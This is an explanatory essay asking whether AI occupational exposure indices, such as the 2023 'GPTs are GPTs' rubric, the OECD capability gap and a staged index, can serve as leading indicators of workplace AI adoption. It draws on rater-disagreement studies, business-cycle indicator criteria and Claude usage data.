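# Can AI Exposure Indices Predict Where AI Will Be Adopted at Work?

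## What exposure indices measure and how they are built

An AI exposure index scores occupations by how much of their work AI could do. The Iceberg Index, for example, puts a wage value on the skills that AI systems can perform. Its developers and some other researchers hold that such scores predict where people will use AI at work. Whether they do depends first on what the scores measure, which varies from index to index.

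*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) lists the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum among the institutions outside academia that rely on exposure scores. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes its own categories in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

### Exposure, adoption and labour impact

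Nearly every index treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, which are individual pieces of work such as preparing a tax return. The tasks usually come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, and it includes workers' answers about how often they do a task and how relevant it is to their job. Researchers score the tasks, then average the scores for each occupation, often using those answers as weights.

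O\*NET describes American jobs as they currently stand, so any index built on it has the same limits. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the database has no separate category for the data workers whose labour goes into AI systems, many of them in poorer countries, and that twelve quarterly updates since 2023 have added, dropped and re-rated tasks. People with the same job title can also do quite different work in different countries. One way to address this is to ask workers directly. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) starts from British surveys in which workers rate how important up to 44 activities are to their job, so two people in the same occupation can get different scores.

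Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Adoption is actual use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveys a nationally representative sample of US workers on how they use generative AI in their jobs, while other researchers count conversations in AI product logs. Labour impact is the resulting change in employment, hiring, hours or pay.

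Exposure, adoption and labour impact can differ within the same occupation. The OECD (2026) measures the gap between what a job demands and what AI can do, and the gap for billing clerks is at or near zero, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*. Their exposure is therefore about as high as the measure allows. If a clinic barred AI tools from patient records, its billing clerks would be just as exposed, but adoption there would be nil. If a second clinic bought a tool that halved the time needed to send invoices, it might employ fewer clerks, or it might keep them all and have them chase unpaid bills that nobody had time for before. The labour impact would depend on that choice, even though adoption would be the same either way.

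### The 2023 rubric

Much of the field still uses or argues against a single set of scores, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The paper sets out a rubric, a fixed set of scoring rules that raters apply to one task at a time. The rater imagines a worker of average expertise with a laptop and a language model, and decides whether the model would cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice the model's help, or would not care. The rubric assumes a model from early 2023, which handles text of up to 2,000 words and has no facts from the past year unless someone types them in.

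Each task gets one of four labels:

- **E0:** the model does not halve the time, or it does so only at a loss of quality.
- **E1:** the model alone, through something like ChatGPT, halves the time.
- **E2:** the model alone falls short, but software that someone could build on top of it would halve the time.
- **E3:** the task needs a system that can also handle images. The analysis merges this label into E2.

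Some tasks are easy to rate. Adjusting and cleaning factory equipment is E0 because more than half of the work requires hands. Others depend on a judgement that another rater could reasonably make differently. The rubric's worked examples rate negotiating a contract E2, since each side could write down its position and a model could help settle the dispute, although many people would first have to accept the new way of working. Prescribing antihistamines is also E2, even though a doctor still has to make the final decision. Any task that needs a high degree of human interaction is rated E0.

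The labels then become occupation scores, and there are three of them because it is unclear how much credit a task should get for software that does not exist yet:

α = E1  β = E1 + 0.5 × E2  ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 stand for the shares of an occupation's tasks with those labels. Alpha counts direct exposure only, beta gives software-dependent tasks half weight, and zeta gives them full weight. (Some later papers write gamma where this one has zeta.) Take an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which three are exposed directly, four with added software and three not at all:

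| Label | Tasks | Counts in α | Counts in β | Counts in ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (E1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| With software (E2) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| None (E0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | 10 | **0.3** | **0.5** | **0.7** |

Eloundou and colleagues prefer beta, but a score of 0.5 is easy to misread as meaning that half the tasks are exposed. In the example, three of the ten tasks are exposed, or seven if tasks that need additional software count. An occupation with five directly exposed tasks and five unexposed ones also scores 0.5, and so does one where every task depends on software that nobody has written. This difference matters for a forecast of adoption, because workers in the first of these could start using a chatbot tomorrow, while adoption in the second has to wait until somebody builds and sells the software.

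The share of occupations counted as highly exposed depends heavily on the weight chosen. By the human ratings, 2.3 per cent of occupations have at least half their tasks exposed under alpha, 21.6 per cent under beta and 47.3 per cent under zeta. The later *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* reports that 1.8 per cent of jobs have over half their tasks affected by language models alone, and just over 46 per cent when current and likely future software is included. The most quoted figures, that about 80 per cent of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19 per cent have at least half, come from beta.

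The half weight represents the extra investment that software requires, but it isn't based on measurement. Mouchel and colleagues say no data can settle the choice of weight, and they show that it determines whether the 2023 scores look too high or too low. They rescored all the O\*NET tasks under a 2026 version of the rubric, in which the imagined system can browse the web and use ordinary office programs. The version of their index calibrated to Claude usage gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores if software-dependent tasks get half weight, and more if they get zero weight.

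The time threshold is a second such choice, and Eloundou and colleagues say it is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected real time savings to fall short of raters' estimates. A task that AI shortens by 40 per cent therefore scores zero, the same as a task AI does not speed up, such as laying a roof. Henseke and colleagues use 25 per cent instead, reasoning that smaller savings can matter too. They also have each rating model spread its probability over the four labels, because an activity as broad as problem solving contains parts that AI can speed up and parts that it cannot.

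To average task scores into a score for each occupation, Eloundou and colleagues give the tasks that O\*NET marks as core twice the weight of supplemental ones. They concede that ignoring finer differences in importance has odd effects, such as a fairly high score for barbers. A barber's task list presumably includes some bookkeeping and ordering of supplies, which a language model can help with. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that if tacit skill or the order of the work matters more than the individual tasks, a task list describes the job poorly and the exposure analysis largely fails.

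Within those limits, the scores measure capability. Eloundou and colleagues do not predict when firms will adopt the technology, and their measure does not separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one. They expect adoption to come first and fastest where the productivity gain is large, which is why they favored a threshold as high as one half. The claim that exposure precedes use grew out of that expectation, which is an assumption in the 2023 paper.

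### Other ways to build an index

Before language models could rate tasks, researchers linked AI to jobs in other ways. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations' labour agency, describes the main ones. Edward Felten and colleagues, in work that began in 2018, linked the two through human abilities. They took the Electronic Frontier Foundation's assessments of progress in areas of AI such as image recognition and language modelling. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then rated how closely each area relates to abilities listed in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm–hand steadiness. Each occupation's score adds up those links, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in that occupation.

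Felten and colleagues standardised their exposure index, which covers 774 occupations, to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes in a comparison of seven exposure models. A score of zero therefore means average exposure rather than no exposure, and the scores do not measure what share of a job AI could do.

In a 2020 paper, Michael Webb used patents to measure exposure. Webb picked out AI patents by keywords such as "neural network", extracted pairs of verbs and nouns from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. An occupation counts as exposed if its tasks share many pairs with the patents. The method relies on a record of what inventors have been working on instead of opinions about AI. But many patented inventions never reach the market, and much of modern AI is not patented.

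These methods disagree about who is exposed, as the ILO brief shows by correlating each index with wages. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 index of automation risk, based on expert judgements of whole occupations, has a correlation of −0.56, so lower-paid work tends to be at higher risk. The newer AI indices rate better-paid work as more exposed, with correlations of 0.27 for Webb's patent index, 0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues' scores and 0.54 for Felten and colleagues'. They agree less about particular jobs. Lund and colleagues report that Morgan Frank and others compared a decade of exposure scores and found them weakly, and sometimes negatively, correlated with one another. Eloundou and colleagues found a closer fit for their own scores, with earlier indices and wages together explaining 60 to 72 per cent of the variation.

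The OECD's capability gap, from May 2026, compares AI's abilities with those that about 900 occupations require. Experts rate AI on a five-level scale in each of nine domains. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* lists these as language, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking (including thinking about one's own thinking), learning and memory, social interaction, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. A smaller gap means higher exposure. The overall gap is 0.8 for office and administrative support, 2.0 for production, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, and 5.8 for legal work.

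Two of those figures differ from what other indices show. Eloundou and colleagues find hardly any exposure in manual work, yet food preparation has one of the smallest gaps in the OECD's list. This is probably because the OECD includes robotics and vision, and because a job that demands a low level in every domain can have a small gap even if no one sells a machine to do it. Mouchel and colleagues' index shifts exposure towards legal and financial occupations, while the OECD places them far from what AI can do, since a lawyer's full profile includes judgement and responsibility as well as documents. Predicting where chatbots will spread and identifying which whole jobs a machine could fill therefore call for different indices.

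Mouchel and colleagues also weighted seven rating models so that the combined scores tracked how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for each task. The resulting index partly reflects adoption, so its agreement with adoption is not independent evidence that exposure precedes adoption. Partly for this reason, they release a version without this weighting.

### The staged index

Every index so far describes AI at one moment. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) score the same tasks at four stages of AI, so an occupation's exposure can rise over time. The stages are machine learning before generative AI, then chatbots, then reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), then AI agents. The last three stages each have a release month, when a leading company first released a widely available system of that kind,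 and a later "inflection" month, when people began to use its capabilities widely at work. These months are November 2022 and March 2023 for chatbots, September 2024 and January 2025 for reasoning models, and May 2025 and January 2026 for agents.

Building the index starts with splitting tasks into parts, because AI is not equally good at every part of a task. For tax preparers, for example, O\*NET's task of preparing returns includes gathering documents, computing taxable income, talking to the client and authorising the return. A language model broke 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimated each one's share of the task's time. Dominski and colleagues used the same list for every stage and rater. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated each subtask at each stage on how much of the time AI could save, whether AI could finish the subtask to a professional standard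 without a person, and whether people keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit expertise.

Averaged over a task's subtasks by time, the ratings give A (time saved), B (completion) and C (human advantage), each from 0 to 100. The task's exposure at a stage is

E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3

Suppose a task has four subtasks of equal length. AI would save 60, 80, 20 and 0 per cent of the time on them, it could finish only the second alone, and people keep an advantage on the last two. Then A, the average time saved, is 40; B, the share of subtasks AI could finish alone, is 25; and C, the share on which people have no advantage, is 50. The task's score is the mean of the three, about 38. An occupation's score averages its task scores across the three models, weighting each task by the share of workers who report doing it.

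Under this formula, a task that AI can neither speed up nor finish would still score 33 if the raters saw no human advantage in it. For time saved and for completion, Dominski and colleagues asked each model to answer once about the technology alone and once with economic, regulatory and organisational constraints in mind, and kept the lower answer. The score therefore already reflects some obstacles to adoption, which brings it closer to actual use than a pure measure of capability would be. The inflection dates also depend on a view of when workplaces adopted the technology.

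The most important fact for any test of foresight is that recent models produced the ratings for all the stages. The chatbot-stage score describes the AI of 2023, but it was produced later, by models that may have learned from text about how people went on to use chatbots. A frozen score, one that a researcher fixed at a known date and never revised, does not have this problem.

### How far raters disagree

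There is no independent measure of exposure to check ratings against, so human raters and models can only be compared with each other. The 2023 paper made the first such comparison. On alpha, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8 per cent of tasks, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. Each rated only about 15 per cent of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who marked 15 per cent of tasks at random would agree about 75 per cent of the time, because both would mostly answer no. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 scores was 0.22 on alpha, 0.59 on beta and 0.65 on zeta. The human raters were also not neutral, since they were the researchers themselves and annotators who had reviewed OpenAI's models, and few had worked in the jobs they rated.

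Later researchers mostly stopped using human raters and relied on models alone, which made the choice of model the weak point. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three frontier models the 2023 rubric and identical tasks. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement fell as low as 57 per cent. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, written by one of the three researchers for IZA World of Labor, includes the original GPT-4 in the comparison and reports that between 14 and 51 per cent of occupations have high direct exposure, depending on the model.

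Scores for a single occupation can vary even more. Economists were 10 per cent exposed by GPT-4's scores, just over 50 per cent by GPT-5's and 80 per cent by Claude's, according to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*. Some of the gap between GPT-4 and the newer models may reflect progress in AI, if the newer models' ratings assume a more capable system. But progress cannot explain the differences among the three newer models, which were released at about the same time.

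Lund and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues found the disagreement greatest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, while scores for purely physical and purely linguistic jobs were stable. Accountants don't fit this pattern neatly. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that they are highly exposed according to Claude 4.5's ratings but rank much lower according to Gemini 2.5's.

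Several other results suggest much closer agreement between raters. The scores from Dominski and colleagues' three raters correlate at 0.87 to 0.91 across tasks and above 0.9 across occupations. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), an index of the work that AI could master through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), also used three models. Their mean task scores were 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6 out of 100, a far smaller gap than the 3.6-fold spread. All three models gave a zero to about 43 per cent of tasks, and most of the difference between their means came from one model scoring the remaining tasks higher.

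Henseke and colleagues made the widest of these comparisons, and their results explain most of the apparent conflict. They had nine models from three vendors rate 1,100 combinations of activity and occupation. The models ranked the combinations in a similar order, with a rank correlation between 0.74 and 0.92 for every pair of models. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent with one model to 38 per cent with another.

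Raters can agree on which jobs are more exposed and still disagree on how many are highly exposed, because a cut-off magnifies small differences. Suppose one rater scores three jobs 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.05. They rank the jobs identically, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the first finds a third of them highly exposed and the second finds none. The 2023 rubric has the same effect on individual tasks, since a rater who expects a time saving of 45 per cent records a 0 and one who expects 55 per cent records a 1. Dominski and colleagues' raters instead estimate the percentage of time saved on each of several subtasks, so small differences in judgement stay small. Even so, the average levels vary considerably between raters. The OpenAI model gives the highest average at the first stage and the lowest at the last, while the Anthropic model gives the lowest at the first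 and the highest at the last, so the three models' estimates differ most on how much AI agents added.

Researchers can reduce some of this noise by giving models evidence to work from and by averaging ratings. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) found that raising one model's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, changed over 20 per cent of its labels. The figure fell below 1.6 per cent when the model was given news articles and research abstracts. Henseke and colleagues put the reliability of a single rater at 0.75 and of all nine together at 0.96. They also found that two versions from one vendor can differ as much as models from rival vendors, so a panel made up only of the latest releases would understate the noise. Averaging cannot remove an error that every model shares, and the ILO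 brief raises the possibility that models overestimate what models can do.

An index's ranking of occupations is much safer to rely on than its estimates of how exposed they are. Roofers will still rank below programmers if the rater changes, but the finding that 19 per cent of workers have half their tasks exposed depends on the choice of rater, threshold, weight and year as much as on the work itself. The ranking also calls for some caution, since a good part of the agreement between raters probably comes from the easy contrast between desk jobs and manual ones. In the staged index, differences between 22 broad groups of occupations account for three quarters of the variation in how much exposure rose. Two raters can agree on nearly all of those differences and still rank accountants very differently among office jobs.

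Predicting which occupations will adopt AI first requires only their ranking by exposure. Absolute scores are needed to treat exposure as a ceiling on adoption, or to claim an asymmetry in which many jobs score high and use little AI while few score low and use much. A rater that gives higher scores puts more occupations in the high-exposure, low-use group and fewer in the low-exposure, high-use group, even though actual AI use is the same. Given the 3.6-fold spread between raters, some of any reported asymmetry could come from the choice of rater.

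## What an index must do to count as a leading indicator

Raters agree well enough on which jobs are more exposed for a forecaster to use the ranking, but it is less clear that the ranking improves a forecast. People imply that it does when they call exposure a leading indicator or adoption a lagging one. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, describes adoption rates, usage patterns and GDP growth as lagging indicators and offers capability tests as a way to judge AI's economic relevance before adoption spreads. The terms "leading" and "lagging" come from research on business cycles, where they have stricter meanings than just being available earlier or later.

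### The business-cycle criteria

Mitchell and Burns began the modern approach in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (1938) by searching 487 American statistical series for ones that signal a recovery. They dated each past recovery by the month around which upturns in production, employment, prices and other activities clustered. Then they counted how many months before or after that date each series had turned up.

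Mitchell and Burns's ideal indicator would cover half a century or more and lead every recovery by the same interval, preferably six months. It would move smoothly, so that every change of direction was meaningful, and its swings would be large enough to indicate roughly the size of the coming change. There would also be good reason to expect its past behaviour to continue. No series had all these traits, so they settled for 71 that were tolerably consistent. They warned readers not to treat the list as a forecasting machine.

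Later researchers turned these traits into working criteria. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, from the business research group that publishes the main US leading index, sorts series by when they turn. Building permits and new orders lead the cycle, employment and production coincide with it, and the average length of unemployment lags behind. The Handbook sets six tests for a series:

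- conformity: it follows the business cycle closely;
- consistent timing: it leads, or lags, in the same way each time;
- economic significance: there is a sensible reason for its timing;
- statistical adequacy: the data are reliable;
- smoothness: it does not jump about from month to month;
- currency: the figures come out promptly.

Moore and Shiskin (1967) explain in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* that prompt publication matters because figures that arrive five or six months late are of little use for deciding whether a turn in the business cycle is under way.

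Even a good indicator gives false signals. One rule of thumb treats three straight monthly falls in the leading index as a warning of recession. The Handbook lists 13 such warnings between 1959 and 2000, and four came more than a year before any recession. Waiting for a fourth month of decline removes two of the false signals but makes the remaining warnings harder to interpret. The lead before a downturn also varies, from eight to 20 months.

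A more recent case was worse. In December 2022, the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* projected a recession starting around the turn of the year. The leading index kept falling, for 23 straight months in all, while the matching index of current conditions reached a record high. The Conference Board then backed off its forecast, as Yardeni QuickTakes' *Leading Indicator Still Misleading* reported.

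Exposure indices do well on some of these criteria. People have an obvious reason to use AI where it is most capable, and researchers can score every occupation within weeks of a new model's release, long before a survey of its use is ready. Consistent timing is harder to establish, because generative AI has spread through workplaces only once, whereas Mitchell and Burns could check a series against many recoveries. But hundreds of occupations are adopting AI at different speeds, so most tests of an exposure index compare occupations with one another instead of comparing cycles.

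### Improving on what forecasters already know

Moving first is only half of what a leading indicator has to do. It must also improve forecasts beyond what was already known, and the standard statement of that condition comes from Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*. Take the best forecast of a series X that uses all available information, U. Then make the forecast again without the past values of another series, Y. Granger says that Y causes X if

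σ²(X | U) < σ²(X | U − Y)

where σ² is the variance of the forecast errors. In words, the forecasts are worse without Y. "Causes" is a misleading word here, since the definition concerns only prediction.

Nobody has all available information, so the result depends on what the forecaster includes. Granger gives the example of a third series that drives both of the others. If the forecaster leaves it out, Y can seem to predict X even though Y contains no special information about X. For AI adoption, the third factor might be computer work. People who spend the day at a screen have tasks that a language model can handle and easy access to the tool. An index could then predict adoption fairly well, but no better than a count of desk jobs would.

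Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argue that such a test should rest mainly on forecasts of data the model has not seen, since a model can fit old data well and still forecast badly. They applied the test to advertising, which tends to rise and fall with the economy. They could not show that past advertising improves forecasts of consumer spending, and found some evidence that spending influences advertising. Adoption could similarly have influenced the staged index, because recent models produced its ratings for past stages of AI.

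### Judging an index on what it knew at the time

In 1991, Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch showed that a test can greatly overstate an index's predictive value if it uses information that came later. They asked whether the US leading index improved forecasts of industrial production over a simple model that used only past production. The index helped substantially when they used the final, revised data, but the benefit disappeared when they used only the figures available at the time of each forecast, and in many cases the simple model did best.

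Revisions are one reason such results can differ. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, show that statisticians eventually raised the growth rate of US industrial production in the second half of 2007 from 0.8 to 2.2 per cent. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that changes to the index's components over the years were another reason. If the compilers chose new components because they fit past recessions, the revised index was bound to fit those recessions well.

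*Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2003) disputed this on behalf of the Conference Board, where both researchers worked. They traced most changes to better or discontinued data, and found that the index improved forecasts of current economic conditions even as its components changed. They also conceded that the 1996 revision removed two false signals from the historical record, and that they could not simply dismiss selection bias.

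Heij and colleagues repeated the exercise for 1989 to 2009 and got nearly the opposite of both earlier results. The index now cut the mean squared error of industrial production forecasts by 10 to 15 per cent but did not improve forecasts of current conditions more broadly. So whether an index leads can depend on the measure and the period. An exposure index that predicts survey answers about AI use might likewise fail to predict traffic in a chatbot's logs.

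To keep hindsight out of the test, researchers must fix an index's labels, weights and cut-offs before anyone has seen the outcome. If a researcher calculates alpha, beta and zeta from the 2023 labels, sees in 2026 that beta matches usage best, and reports that beta predicted adoption, they have used the outcome to choose the measure, even though the labels are three years old. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected the same fault in the leading index.

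### Rank, timing and size

"Exposure leads adoption" can mean that exposed jobs will adopt AI sooner than others, that they will adopt it by a certain date, or that a certain share of their workers will use it. Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others.

The most modest claim is about rank, meaning which jobs adopt AI sooner. Henseke and colleagues support it, reporting that growth in AI use among British workers followed the order of the paper's exposure scores. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* makes a similar claim about labour impact. It describes its categories as a map of where pressure may appear first and states that they do not forecast job losses.

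*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) holds that exposure measures do not indicate any likelihood of adoption. Most scores are indeed not built to measure that likelihood, but workers in exposed jobs might still adopt AI sooner on average, and only data on adoption can show whether they do.

The size claim is about how much adoption will follow. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports that, across countries, an extra 0.10 of national exposure goes with 203 more AI users per 1,000 working-age people. That figure describes differences between countries in early 2026. It would be a forecast only if a country whose exposure rose by 0.10 went on to gain about that many users. Size claims also depend on the absolute level of the scores, which varies greatly with the rater.

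A fixed score cannot by itself support the timing claim, which is about when adoption will happen. Suppose the share of workers using AI in each job equals the job's score multiplied by S, a number that rises from 0 to 1 as the technology spreads. A job with a score of 0.8 reaches 20 per cent adoption when S is 0.25, and a job with a score of 0.4 gets there when S is 0.5. The first job always gets there earlier, so the ranking holds, but S could reach 0.5 in 2026 or in 2040 with the same scores. Predicting dates therefore requires a separate estimate of how S changes over time.

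*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) estimates how much of each occupation's work AI could automate, and projects that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Exposure scores don't include dates, so the timing of that peak depends on the assumed speed of adoption.

A score that changes over time could in principle do better, and Lund and colleagues want indices updated as AI improves. Such a score would have to rise before adoption does, by a fairly steady interval. The staged index gives a first idea of this, with gaps of four, four and eight months between release and inflection. But three gaps are very few, and the inflection dates are themselves judgements about adoption, so they are not independent evidence of a lead.

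### The test

For the rank claim, all this reduces to one equation, with one row of data for each occupation:

later adoption = a + b × (adoption now) + c × (frozen score) + d × (baseline traits) + error

The baseline traits are easily found facts about the job, such as its pay or how much of it is office work. The index has to predict better than these traits and current adoption do together. It counts as a leading indicator only if its coefficient, c, stays positive with everything else in the equation. The coefficient should also stay positive when the researcher estimates the equation on one period and uses it to forecast the next. *The Jagged Global Economy* sets up a similar test for countries of whether exposure explains adoption beyond white-collar share and national income.

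An invented example shows why we need to account for current adoption. For each of five occupations, the table gives a frozen exposure score, the share of workers who use AI now, and two possible outcomes two years later.

| Occupation | Frozen score | Use now | Later use, outcome A | Later use, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 0.9 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Software developer | 0.7 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
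| Accountant | 0.6 | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Teacher | 0.4 | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Roofer | 0.1 | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In outcome A, the scores have a correlation of 0.93 with later use, but the index would not improve a forecast made from the survey of current use. Every occupation's later use is exactly one and a half times its current use, so b is 1.5 and c is zero in the equation. Paralegals and developers have different scores but the same current use, and their later use is also the same. The same is true of accountants and teachers.

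In outcome B, the job with the higher score pulls ahead in both pairs. Later use equals current use plus 50 times the score, minus 5, so c is 50 and each extra 0.1 of exposure goes with five more percentage points of later use. The index is a leading indicator here, but its correlation with later use is 0.98, close to the 0.93 in outcome A. So a strong correlation between an old score and later adoption isn't enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

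(The numbers fit exactly so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. Real data would scatter, and a real test would need many more than five occupations to include any baseline traits.)

The result also depends on when the test starts. In late 2022 hardly anyone used generative AI at work, so adoption at that point was a poor predictor of who would use it later, and an index could easily do better. Three years later, adoption already reflects much of what made some jobs suitable for AI. The same index could pass the test from the first date and fail it from the second, which would mean that it was a leading indicator at first but later became out of date.

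Noisy surveys can also make an index look better than it is. Dominski and colleagues compare exposure with reported use in occupations with as few as 20 respondents. If half the workers in an occupation use AI, an estimate from 20 respondents has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A score that tracks true current use will then correct some of the survey's error, so c will be positive even if the score contains no information about the future. Averaging several earlier surveys would reduce this effect.

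### Matching today's adoption

Researchers often check an exposure index against current usage. This is reasonable, since, as Dominski and colleagues remark, a measure of exposure would be of little value if it did not correlate with actual use. But this checks how well the index describes the present, and an index that matched current usage perfectly would be useless as a forecast.

Suppose someone replaced the scores in the table with 0.40, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.04. The new scores would match current use exactly but add nothing to the survey. In outcome B, they would give paralegals and developers the same forecast, although the two jobs end ten points apart. The original scores match current use less well, but they get that difference right.

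An index can anticipate adoption only where its scores differ from current use. The main test is whether AI use grows faster in high-scoring jobs with few AI users today than in lower-scoring jobs with equally few.

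## The argument that capability comes before adoption

Forecasters who expect AI use to grow fastest in high-scoring jobs with few AI users usually reason that AI's abilities decide where people will use it, and that the use takes time to arrive. Several papers state parts of this reasoning. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Quality: people use AI for a task only where it does the task well enough.
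2. Delay: capability arrives before use, because firms adjust slowly.
3. Measurement: the index records capability correctly, and does so before the use begins.
4. Catch-up: use rises towards capability, roughly in the order of the scores.

The conclusion is that jobs with high exposure scores but little AI use today will adopt AI next. The premises about quality, delay and measurement don't establish this, because together they only set an upper limit on use. The forecast depends on the premise about catch-up, which has the least evidence behind it.

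### Use and quality

The evidence for the quality premise is good. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) sorts people's use of Claude by the ratings that Eloundou and colleagues gave each task in 2023. The usage data come from four Anthropic Economic Index reports, which match samples of Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. Tasks that a language model alone could do in half the time accounted for 68 per cent of the use, tasks that needed extra software for 29 per cent, and unexposed tasks for 3 per cent. This means 97 per cent of the use fell on tasks rated feasible in 2023.

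That figure means little without knowing what share of all tasks is feasible. In the study by Eloundou and colleagues, human raters marked 47 per cent of all tasks as exposed, with or without extra software, and GPT-4 marked 56 per cent. If people had spread their Claude use evenly over the O\*NET list, about half of it would have gone to feasible tasks. The table uses the human ratings.

| 2023 rating | Share of all tasks | Share of Claude use | Use compared with an even spread |
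|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (E1) | 15% | 68% | 4.5 times |
| With software (E2) | 32% | 29% | 0.9 times |
| None (E0) | 53% | 3% | 0.06 times |

An average directly exposed task drew about 80 times as much use as an average unexposed one. With GPT-4's ratings, the ratio is about 70. The result in the middle row is weaker, since tasks that need extra software drew slightly less use than they would if use were spread evenly. That fits the idea that these tasks can't draw much use until the software is available, but it also means that most of the 97 per cent comes from directly exposed tasks, the narrowest category in the rubric.

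The comparison makes the index look somewhat better than it is. The task shares count every task once, while the usage shares count traffic, so a few popular tasks can change the usage totals a lot. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, ten tasks made up 19 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai in February 2026. Part of the fit also comes from the data source. Conversation logs contain work that people can do in text, and the 2023 raters marked most hands-on work as unexposed, so the logs and the ratings were bound to agree on obvious cases such as cleaning machinery.

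One objection is that people also use AI where it works badly or where little of the job suits it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that 1.5 per cent of workers in the least exposed fifth of occupations use generative AI, against nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. Anthropic's Economic Index report from January 2026 found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, so people evidently bring it work that it can't finish.

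Neither finding weakens the premise much. The European scores describe whole occupations, and even jobs with very little exposure include some paperwork, so a little AI use in them is compatible with a rule about tasks. Failed attempts to use AI matter only if people keep making them. The premise is easiest to defend when it refers to lasting use, but that also makes it harder to check. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the instructions that developers write for AI agents, points out that a usage record shows that someone used AI, but not whether they have come to rely on it.

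### The delay before use

Economists have long argued that general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, pay off slowly because firms must first find new ways to organize work around them. Eloundou and colleagues expect the same of language models. They add that the need for human supervision may slow adoption at first, until people learn when to trust the output. Lund and colleagues also argue that a technology's effects lag well behind its capabilities.

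The most often cited evidence of a delay is the gap between theoretical exposure and what Massenkoff and McCrory call observed exposure. Observed exposure counts a task only if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and enough work-related use of it appears in Claude's traffic. Automated use gets full weight, and use in which Claude assists a person gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

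Suppose a job has four tasks of equal length, and a language model alone could speed up three of them. Claude automates one of the three, helps with another and is not used for the third. Theoretical exposure is 75 per cent, and observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 37.5 per cent. Heavy use of Claude on the fourth task would not raise observed exposure, because the 2023 ratings exclude that task.

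Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that computer and mathematical occupations have an observed exposure of 33 per cent, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94 per cent. Programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 per cent. About 30 per cent of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have none, because their tasks appear too rarely in the data.

Much of the gap between 33 and 94 per cent is probably unused capability. But the measure gives assistance only half weight, which widens the gap. In the invented job, a third of the gap comes from the task where Claude helps. A programmer who relied on Claude's help for every task but never handed one over would score only 50 per cent. The measure also excludes use of other companies' products. For both reasons, it understates how much computer work involves AI. Observed exposure stays within the feasible tasks, but this is not evidence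 for the quality premise, because the definition counts only feasible tasks.

A more serious objection to the delay premise is that much AI use does not depend on firms adjusting. Anyone with a browser can ask a chatbot to redraft a letter on the day a model comes out. For directly exposed tasks, capability and use could therefore arrive almost together, and an index would give no useful advance notice. Eloundou and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which models help to build the software that makes them useful, which could shorten the delay for the remaining tasks.

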